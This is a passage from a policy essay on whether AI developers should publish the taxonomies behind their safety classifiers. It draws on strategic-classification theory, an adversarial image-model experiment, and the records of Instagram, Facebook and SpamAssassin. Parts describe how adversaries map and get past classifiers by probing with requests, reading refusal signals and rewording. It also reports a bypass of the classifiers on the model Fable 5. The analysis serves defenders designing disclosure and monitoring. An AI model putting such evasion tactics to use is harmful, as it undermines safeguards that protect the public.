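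In this model, someone who knows the rule can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess, so secrecy can only change results from acceptance to rejection. Each change creates a mistake if the person deserved acceptance and corrects one if they didn't. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule made, so if more than twice that many results change, it must create more mistakes than it corrects. In the example, the public rule made no mistakes and 10% of the results changed, so this condition holds. When it doesn't hold, secrecy may increase, reduce or not change the number of mistakes.

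The team also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who learned about a hidden rule from a sample of past decisions and then adjusted details such as the amount they asked for. With small samples, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. It still lowered accuracy by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than most borrowers could collect.

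Secrecy hurt some applicants more than others. In one simulation based on Prosper's social network, an applicant would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged. Nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was turned down. A hidden rule puts people with few useful contacts at a disadvantage. With a safety classifier, those people are more likely to be ordinary users than adversaries who share information with each other.

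No real borrower changed an application in this experiment, and the "correct" decisions came from Prosper's own risk scores. The price of opacity compares a hidden rule with the same rule made public, but a firm that planned to keep its rule secret might choose a different one. In the worked example, the firm could set its threshold at 5 and make no mistakes if secrecy stopped all the applicants from changing their scores. Ghalme and colleagues find that a firm can learn a good hidden rule if it knows how people will respond, but they consider that knowledge unrealistic.

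### Adversaries who can go further

So far, honest and dishonest applicants could raise their scores by the same amount. But an adversary may be willing to put much more work into rewording a request than a nurse would. Suppose the 500 applicants who score below 5 are all adversaries. The 500 honest applicants can still raise their scores by only 1 point, and the adversaries can raise theirs by more. The threshold is 6, but when the firm hides it, everyone believes it is 5.5.

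| Adversaries can raise their scores by | Errors with a public threshold | Errors with a hidden threshold | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 100 honest applicants rejected | +10 points |
| 2 points | 100 adversaries accepted | 100 honest applicants rejected | 0 |
| 3 points | 200 adversaries accepted | 100 honest applicants rejected | −10 points |

With a reach of 3 points, adversaries can move from 3 to 6, so publishing the threshold lets in everyone between 3 and 5. Hiding the threshold keeps them all out, because they stop at 5.5. Secrecy now halves the number of mistakes, though all the remaining mistakes affect honest applicants.

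The firm can't solve this by choosing a stricter public threshold. A threshold of 8 would keep out every adversary but reject 200 honest applicants. Any threshold between 6 and 8 would also produce 200 errors, divided between admitted adversaries and rejected honest applicants.

The count also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If accepting an adversary does ten times as much harm as rejecting an honest applicant, secrecy is already far better at a reach of 2 points, even though total errors are equal there. The ratio could be much higher than ten for biological weapons, but a developer might reasonably put it below one for routine debugging.

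Secrecy works here only because adversaries do no more than they think they need to. A cautious adversary who could add 3 points would add all 3, so knowing the threshold would make no difference. Real adversaries have some reason to hold back, since making a request look much safer may also make the answer less useful.

### Publishing part of the rule

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the firm can disclose part of its rule. People begin with beliefs about which rules the firm might be using, and the firm can eliminate some of these, but not the real one. For example, a lender might announce that it ignores collateral, or an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover.

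In one of their examples, undeserving applicants have a score of 0 and deserving ones have 0.4. The actual threshold is 0.5, and an applicant gives up a tenth of what acceptance is worth to raise their score by 0.1. Applicants initially think there is a 20% chance that the threshold is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

| What the firm publishes | Undeserving applicants | Deserving applicants |
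|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Aim for 0.5 and get in | Aim for 0.5 and get in |
| Nothing | Aim for 0.7 and get in | Aim for 0.7 and get in |
| That the threshold isn't 0.7 | Aim for 0.1 and fail | Aim for 0.5 and get in |

Once the firm rules out a threshold of 0.7, the probability that the threshold is 0.1 rises to two-thirds. An undeserving applicant can get that chance of acceptance at a cost of 0.1, for an expected gain of about 0.57. That is more than the 0.5 they would gain by guaranteeing acceptance at a cost of 0.5. A deserving applicant starts at 0.4 and can guarantee acceptance at a cost of only 0.1. The hint therefore separates the two groups perfectly, which neither full disclosure nor silence does.

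This is encouraging for graded disclosure, but a developer would struggle to copy it. The hint works because it leaves undeserving applicants with a false belief, which a single rejection would correct. The firm must also know what people believe and how difficult each change is for them. Cohen and colleagues show that even with that knowledge, finding the best hint can be computationally intractable, although they give an efficient method for the case where people consider every possible rule equally likely.

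Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for applicants with a single score. If the firm wants to reject as few deserving people as possible, it can do no better than publish the whole rule. If it wants to accept as few undeserving people as possible, publishing nothing is always at least as good as publishing everything, although a partial hint may be better than both. They call accepting an undeserving person a "false positive", which for a safety classifier would mean missing a harmful request. A developer worried about blocking biology students and one worried about weapons could therefore accept the same model and make opposite decisions about what to publish.

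### An experiment with 181 image models

These results come from theory and simulated applicants. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran attacks on real models. They measured the value of knowing only whether a model has a defence.

The models label pictures, and an attacker can alter a picture so slightly that people don't notice but the model gives it the wrong label. Attackers without access to the target can prepare the picture on a stand-in model of their own and then submit it to the target once. Defences include training a model to resist altered pictures.

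Fenaux and colleagues collected nine attacks and 190 models. Of the 181 models that worked with every attack, they used 18 as stand-ins and 163 as targets. Some targets classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the others classified images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Attackers generally did better when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. Averaged over the nine attacks, undefended CIFAR-10 targets mislabelled 77% of the pictures with an undefended stand-in and 27% with a defended one. Defended targets mislabelled 15% with an undefended stand-in and 21% with a defended one. On ImageNet, switching from an undefended to a defended stand-in raised the error rate of defended targets only from 30.0% to 32.6%, and two of the weakest attacks showed the opposite pattern. The strength of the stand-in's defence made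 little consistent difference.

Earlier tests used only undefended stand-in models, so they underestimated the danger to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a defended stand-in did 3.73 times as much damage to defended models as the best attack without one.

### The two games

To find out how much disclosure harms the defender, Fenaux and colleagues treated these results as a game in which the defender chooses whether to use a defended model and the attacker chooses which kind of stand-in to use. The table shows the percentage of pictures the target gets wrong under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks. Higher percentages favor the attacker.

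| Attacker's stand-in | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the simultaneous game, neither side knows the other's choice. On CIFAR-10, a defended model is better for the defender whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out and uses a defended model as its stand-in, which results in an error rate of 29.47%. In the sequential game, the defender announces its choice first. It again chooses a defended model and the error rate is the same, so disclosing the choice does not help the attacker.

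ImageNet is less simple because defended models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, 28.34% compared with 24.22% for undefended models. If the attacker uses a defended stand-in, the defender would do slightly better with an undefended model. But then the attacker would want to switch to an undefended stand-in, and the defender would want to switch back. The defender does best by choosing at random, using an undefended model 21.53% of the time, which gives an expected error rate of 36.07%. If the defender has to announce its choice, it picks a defended model and the attacker uses a defended stand-in, which raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points to 36.41%.

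Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both collections. Disclosure increased the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, disclosure did not increase the error rate on CIFAR-10 but increased it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These losses are small because a sensible attacker would guess the target probably has a defence. Secrecy helps far more against an attacker who guesses wrong. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who wrongly assumes the target is undefended causes an error rate of 15.68% instead of 29.47%.

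The experiment also couldn't show any benefit from disclosure, only how much it hurts the defender. In the sequential game the defender has to commit to one model, and Fenaux and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can never do worse under that rule than in the simultaneous game. A defender could instead announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time and keep only each random choice secret. This would follow Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random choice as the key. Based on the numbers in the table, the attacker still couldn't push the expected error rate above 36.07%.

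Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a secret mixture of different defences might protect a system better than one known defence, though they didn't test this. The developer of a safety classifier could train several classifiers and choose one at random for each request, so that an adversary wouldn't know which one they had to get past. This would help less against someone exploiting the taxonomy, since all the classifiers would enforce the same taxonomy.

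The experiment is weak evidence about safety classifiers for other reasons too. It uses pictures, which an attacker can alter without changing what people see in them, whereas rewording a request can change its meaning. The attacker gets one try, while people who use an AI model can usually send many requests. The experiment also measures only the harm from revealing that a defence exists, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already done by telling the public that they use safety classifiers. It doesn't directly measure the harm from publishing a taxonomy.

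### Who can adapt, at what cost, and what they could learn anyway

Publishing a rule reduces mistakes when honest people can use it and adversaries can't use it much better than they can. How much each group can adapt depends on what is disclosed. A biologist who reads that Fable 5 blocks questions about virology can apply for vetted access, while an adversary learns little of use from the same sentence. But a low recall figure for one category gives only adversaries a reason to change what they do.

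How hard it is to adapt matters as much. Cofone and Strandburg made this one of their conditions for harmful gaming, and in the worked example the public threshold stopped working only when adversaries could raise their scores by more than honest applicants could. Rewording a request takes little effort, so developers may have to make adapting harder in other ways, such as suspending accounts after repeated blocks. Suspensions that mostly affect adversaries limit how far they can adapt and make it safer to publish the rule, but much of that advantage disappears if suspensions also affect nurses who reword an innocent question three times.

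Secrecy can also produce more errors than disclosure if adversaries discover the rule and honest applicants don't. Suppose the adversaries in the worked example can raise their scores by 3 points and discover the hidden threshold by experimenting, while honest applicants still believe it is 5.5. The firm then accepts 200 adversaries and rejects 100 honest applicants, an error rate of 30%. The rate would have been 20% with a public threshold and 10% if the threshold had stayed secret. A developer that keeps its taxonomy private is therefore betting that adversaries can't learn most of it by sending requests and watching which ones the classifier blocks.

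## What adversaries learn from a published taxonomy in practice

An adversary can learn a good deal without a taxonomy. Anyone with access to Fable 5 can send a request and see whether a classifier blocks it. Anthropic reported that researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers in June 2026 just by prompting the model.

Sending requests also shows what the classifier does, while a taxonomy shows only what the developer intends it to do. For example, Anthropic's published list gives no single expected result for low-risk cybersecurity requests, so an adversary can't use it to predict what will happen to a particular one. A taxonomy is more useful for deciding what to try first and for learning what a classifier isn't meant to catch. Anthropic names several subjects outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, including web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. It doesn't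 specify which of these its other classifiers block, so an adversary would still have to send requests to find out.

### What makes learning by trial harder

Developers can make this kind of learning expensive. Suppose an adversary needs 500 blocked requests to work out where part of the boundary runs, and the developer suspends any account after ten blocks. The adversary would need 50 accounts. Someone who reads the same information in a published definition needs none, and the developer never learns that they read it. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

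Some companies already penalise violations in this way. OpenAI cuts off organisations that keep sending high-risk requests. After the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, Facebook adopted a "one-strike" policy for its live video service, which restricted people who had broken certain rules.

A strict limit on blocks also affects honest users, some far more than others. A programmer whose harmless requests are mistakenly blocked one time in 2,000 would reach ten blocks after about 20,000 requests, while a biologist whose harmless requests are mistakenly blocked one time in ten would reach ten blocks after about 100. A developer could reduce this unfairness by counting only blocks in its most harmful categories.

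A limit on requests per hour slows an adversary but doesn't stop a patient one. Monitoring may do more, because Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the event. Someone who sends dozens of versions of a forbidden request may therefore attract attention even if the last one succeeds.

Monitoring works better when people with a good reason to ask have another way to get access. In October 2026 Anthropic merged two access programmes into one with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response, the Red Team tier adds authorised penetration testing, and the Specialized tier is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. A penetration tester whose firm has joined has little reason to keep testing Fable 5's limits, so people who keep testing them stand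 out more. But only organisations can apply for the Red Team tier, so a freelancer doing the same work may still look like an adversary.

An adversary also learns less from a refusal if they can't tell what caused it. The model may have declined by itself, a classifier may have flagged the request as harmful, or the request may have fallen inside the safety margin. Anthropic tells users when a classifier has blocked a request, which rules out the first explanation. Naming the category as well would help a nurse decide whether to rephrase, apply for access or complain, but it would also show an adversary which rule to work around. A developer could compromise by naming the broad category and withholding the classifier's score, which is of little use to users but could help an adversary tell whether one attempt had come closer to getting through than the last.

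### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, Instagram began restricting hashtags used by communities that promote eating disorders, banning searches for some and attaching warnings to others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that users misspelled the tags to get round the restrictions, and that the misspellings became increasingly complex. A later study by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), examined over two million posts and found that unusual spellings also became more frequent over time.

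Instagram users didn't need a published rule to adapt, since they could search for a banned tag and see that the search failed. The researchers therefore recorded how people adapted to enforcement, and couldn't show whether users would have adapted faster if the company had published a full list of restricted tags.

Evasion may not explain every misspelling either. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some variants may have spread because members liked them. A ban on particular tags is also much cruder than a safety classifier that reads a whole request, so these studies are a poor guide to how easily people could evade such a classifier.

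The restrictions may also have done harm. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with the misspelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community. Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that could help. People have less reason to evade that kind of response, so a developer would risk less by explaining when it appears.

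TikTok users have developed a similar vocabulary, often called "algospeak", in which "unalive" means "kill". Such words suggest that users expect a penalty for using the ordinary ones. The vocabulary alone doesn't establish whether they learned to expect this from TikTok's published guidelines, a removed video or other users' guesses.

### Facebook's enforcement guidelines

Facebook is a closer comparison because it published detailed rules it had previously kept private. In May 2017 its head of policy, Monika Bickert, wrote that the company didn't always share details because "we don't want to encourage people to find workarounds" (Bickert (2017), in *Facebook’s Community Standards*). On 24 April 2018, Facebook published the guidelines its reviewers used.

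In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) wrote that Facebook was publishing the guidelines to help people understand where it drew the line on difficult questions and to let outsiders, including experts, suggest improvements. Facebook also promised a searchable archive of changes.

Facebook's new guidelines settled many borderline cases. Lapowsky and Levy (2018) reported in *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* that the 27-page document defined more than 20 offences. It classed someone who had killed four people as a "mass murderer" and someone who had killed two or three as a "serial murderer", and it let admirers of a serial murderer say slightly more. Bickert (2018) explained in *Hard Questions*, a companion post, that Facebook would let someone use a racial slur about themselves as a form of empowerment. These rules are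 much like expected classifications for types of post.

Lapowsky and Levy report that Facebook still left out information, in areas such as terrorism, that could help people avoid detection. Facebook thus varied how much it disclosed by topic, but gave the general public and vetted outsiders the same version.

Facebook's change of mind about publishing its rules is only weak evidence that it had stopped worrying about people gaming them. Haridasani, in *Facebook wants to be more transparent with its content policy*, links the decision to an effort to regain public trust after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. A company under that much pressure might publish its rules even if it expected some people to exploit them.

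Comparing violations before and after Facebook published its guidelines in April 2018 would not show the effect of publication either. The Guardian had published large parts of a leaked training document in May 2017, so determined adversaries could already read many of the rules. Facebook had also increased its number of reviewers by more than 40% in a year, and it introduced appeals for individual posts on the day it published the guidelines. Any of these changes could have caused a rise or fall in violations. Facebook later acknowledged that "bad actors adapt as technology evolves", but it was describing adaptation to its detection systems, not to the published guidelines.

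### SpamAssassin's public rules

SpamAssassin, a free email filter, discloses far more than Facebook did. It applies hundreds of rules, each of which checks for one feature of a message and has a score. SpamAssassin classifies a message as spam if the scores of the matching rules add up to more than a threshold, usually 5. Anyone can download the rules, and SpamAssassin's *Scores* tells readers where to find the current scores. A spammer can therefore run the whole filter without risking an account or being watched.

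Kozlowski (2006), writing on a mailing list for Linux developers, quotes the claim that "every good spammer" changes a message until it passes the filter and only then sends it out. Spammers did the same with secret filters, but more slowly. In jmason.ie's *Spam* (2004), SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason explains that they opened accounts with email providers such as AOL and sent themselves test messages. His team had assumed that one common trick was aimed at free filters like theirs. Then he found a spamming program's manual, which described the trick as a way past AOL's secret filter and didn't mention the free ones.

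SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* accepts that publishing rules helps spammers "but only to a degree". Many spammers don't follow the rules' development. One public rule for a phrase from an old chain letter still caught spam after many years. Most spammers also buy their software from someone else, so they can't adapt to some rules until the supplier releases a new version and they install it. In the meantime, outsiders can test a public rule and find its weaknesses.

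Contributors disagreed about how quickly a public rule stops working. In SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton describes a rapid loss when someone posted a rule on the users' mailing list. Mason tracked one rule in a collection of spam from January 2004 to May 2005 for jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). Their observations cover four kinds of exposure:

| Exposure | Reported effect | Basis |
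|---|---|---|
| Contributors discussed how a rule worked | No noticeable loss | Wilton's experience |
| Developers put a rule in the public code repository before release | Little change over four months | Mason's one rule |
| SpamAssassin released the rule to its users | Slow decline over eight months | Mason's one rule |
| Someone posted a rule's exact text on the mailing list | About 80% less effective, usually within 16 hours | Wilton's experience |

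Mason's four months before release are the most useful part of this record, because the rule was public but most users' filters weren't yet enforcing it. Spammers who followed the repository could have reacted, and apparently few did. However, Mason picked a very successful rule to show that some rules last, so it isn't representative of the others.

Wilton was puzzled by his observation because spammers could easily download the same rules. A post on the list may have shown the rule to people who would never have looked for it. Or administrators may have installed the rule as soon as they read the post, in which case spammers were reacting to enforcement rather than to the post. Wilton gave no data that would distinguish the two explanations. If the first explanation is right, a developer that announces a taxonomy on its front page informs more adversaries than one that puts the same text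 deep in a technical document, although it also helps more users.

Mason agreed that public rules were a problem but thought an open project had to accept it. He recommended secrecy when it could help convict a spammer, and otherwise wanted to publish new rules faster than spammers could adapt. He said other techniques existed but declined to discuss them there.

In a larger study of the same contest, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on about 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For each message, they recorded which rules matched and which version had the most matches. The version released in January 2007 had the most matches for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

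Most techniques became less common after SpamAssassin began detecting them. One fell from 23% of spam to 1%, but another rose from 2% to 11%. About 41% of the messages belonged to a group that every version of SpamAssassin caught fairly well, so evidently many spammers kept sending messages that public rules could detect.

Guerra and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of publication from that of enforcement, because each release put new rules into use and made them easy to read at the same time. The declines may also have happened without the rules, because SpamAssassin's developers wrote rules for techniques they had already seen, and a technique at the height of its popularity is likely to become less common.

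Most spammers don't adapt to a filter's rules; they lose some messages and send millions more. That is reassuring for an email provider, but less so for a safety classifier's developer who is worried about weapons and has to consider the few adversaries who would read everything. SpamAssassin's maintainers knew that some phishing gangs, among the more technically skilled spammers, kept track of their rules.

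### Fable 5 after the list appeared

Anthropic published its detailed list of cybersecurity categories only after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. The list therefore can't have caused the bypass that led to the suspension, but it might still help attackers find bypasses faster.

On 30 June Anthropic said nobody had yet found a Fable 5 bypass that worked across a wide range of harmful tasks. Since July researchers have been able to report bypasses privately through HackerOne, so public reports are a poor measure of how many bypasses people have found. In November Anthropic described Fable 5.2's safeguards as being as robust as before, but adversaries could read the list while both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were in use, so that comparison can't be used to measure the list's effect.

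Even a complete count of bypasses wouldn't settle the question. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days before the suspension, too short a period to compare with the months after the list appeared. Several other things also changed at about the same time. Poireault (2026) reported the new classifier and the HackerOne programme together on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal called the programme a big change in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), noting that ChatGPT's bug bounty still didn't accept bypasses of this kind.

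The new programme alone might explain a hypothetical rise from two reports to Anthropic in June to 12 in July, and the new classifier might explain a fall. The suspension had also made Fable 5 famous among people who enjoy testing safeguards.

A controlled test could give a clearer answer. A developer could give two groups of testers the same classifier and the same number of hours, but show the taxonomy to only one group. If successes were rare, the test would need many testers, for example more than 400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Measuring how long each tester took to succeed might require fewer.

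### How much different levels of detail reveal

The harm from publishing a taxonomy depends on what adversaries can already find out. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses applies similar reasoning by taking account of the tools attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have rated as severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

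By that standard, broad categories reveal very little, because companies' usage policies already forbid things like ransomware. Wilton's experience offers some support for this, since contributors could discuss what a spam rule did without making it noticeably less effective. Categories may also last longer than spam rules. Many SpamAssassin rules detect incidental features, such as a formatting quirk, that a spammer can change without changing the message, but someone who wants ransomware can't avoid the category without asking for something else.

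Definitions of borderline cases reveal more, because they show where a small change in a request would alter its treatment. Facebook is the best example of a company publishing such definitions, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate their effect. Facebook left out details about terrorism, which shows only that it expected those details to help people avoid detection. For Fable 5, the boundary between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability searches initially depended on what other models could find. An adversary could have used that definition to choose a starting point, but would still have had to send requests to learn which ones the classifier would stop.

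The closest evidence on individual test items comes from the publication of SpamAssassin's exact rules, and it is mixed. Mason's rule kept most of its effect for months, while rules posted on the mailing list reportedly lost most of theirs within a day. A rule is part of the filter, so it reveals more than a single test item with its expected classification, though a large set of such items could reveal more than any one rule.
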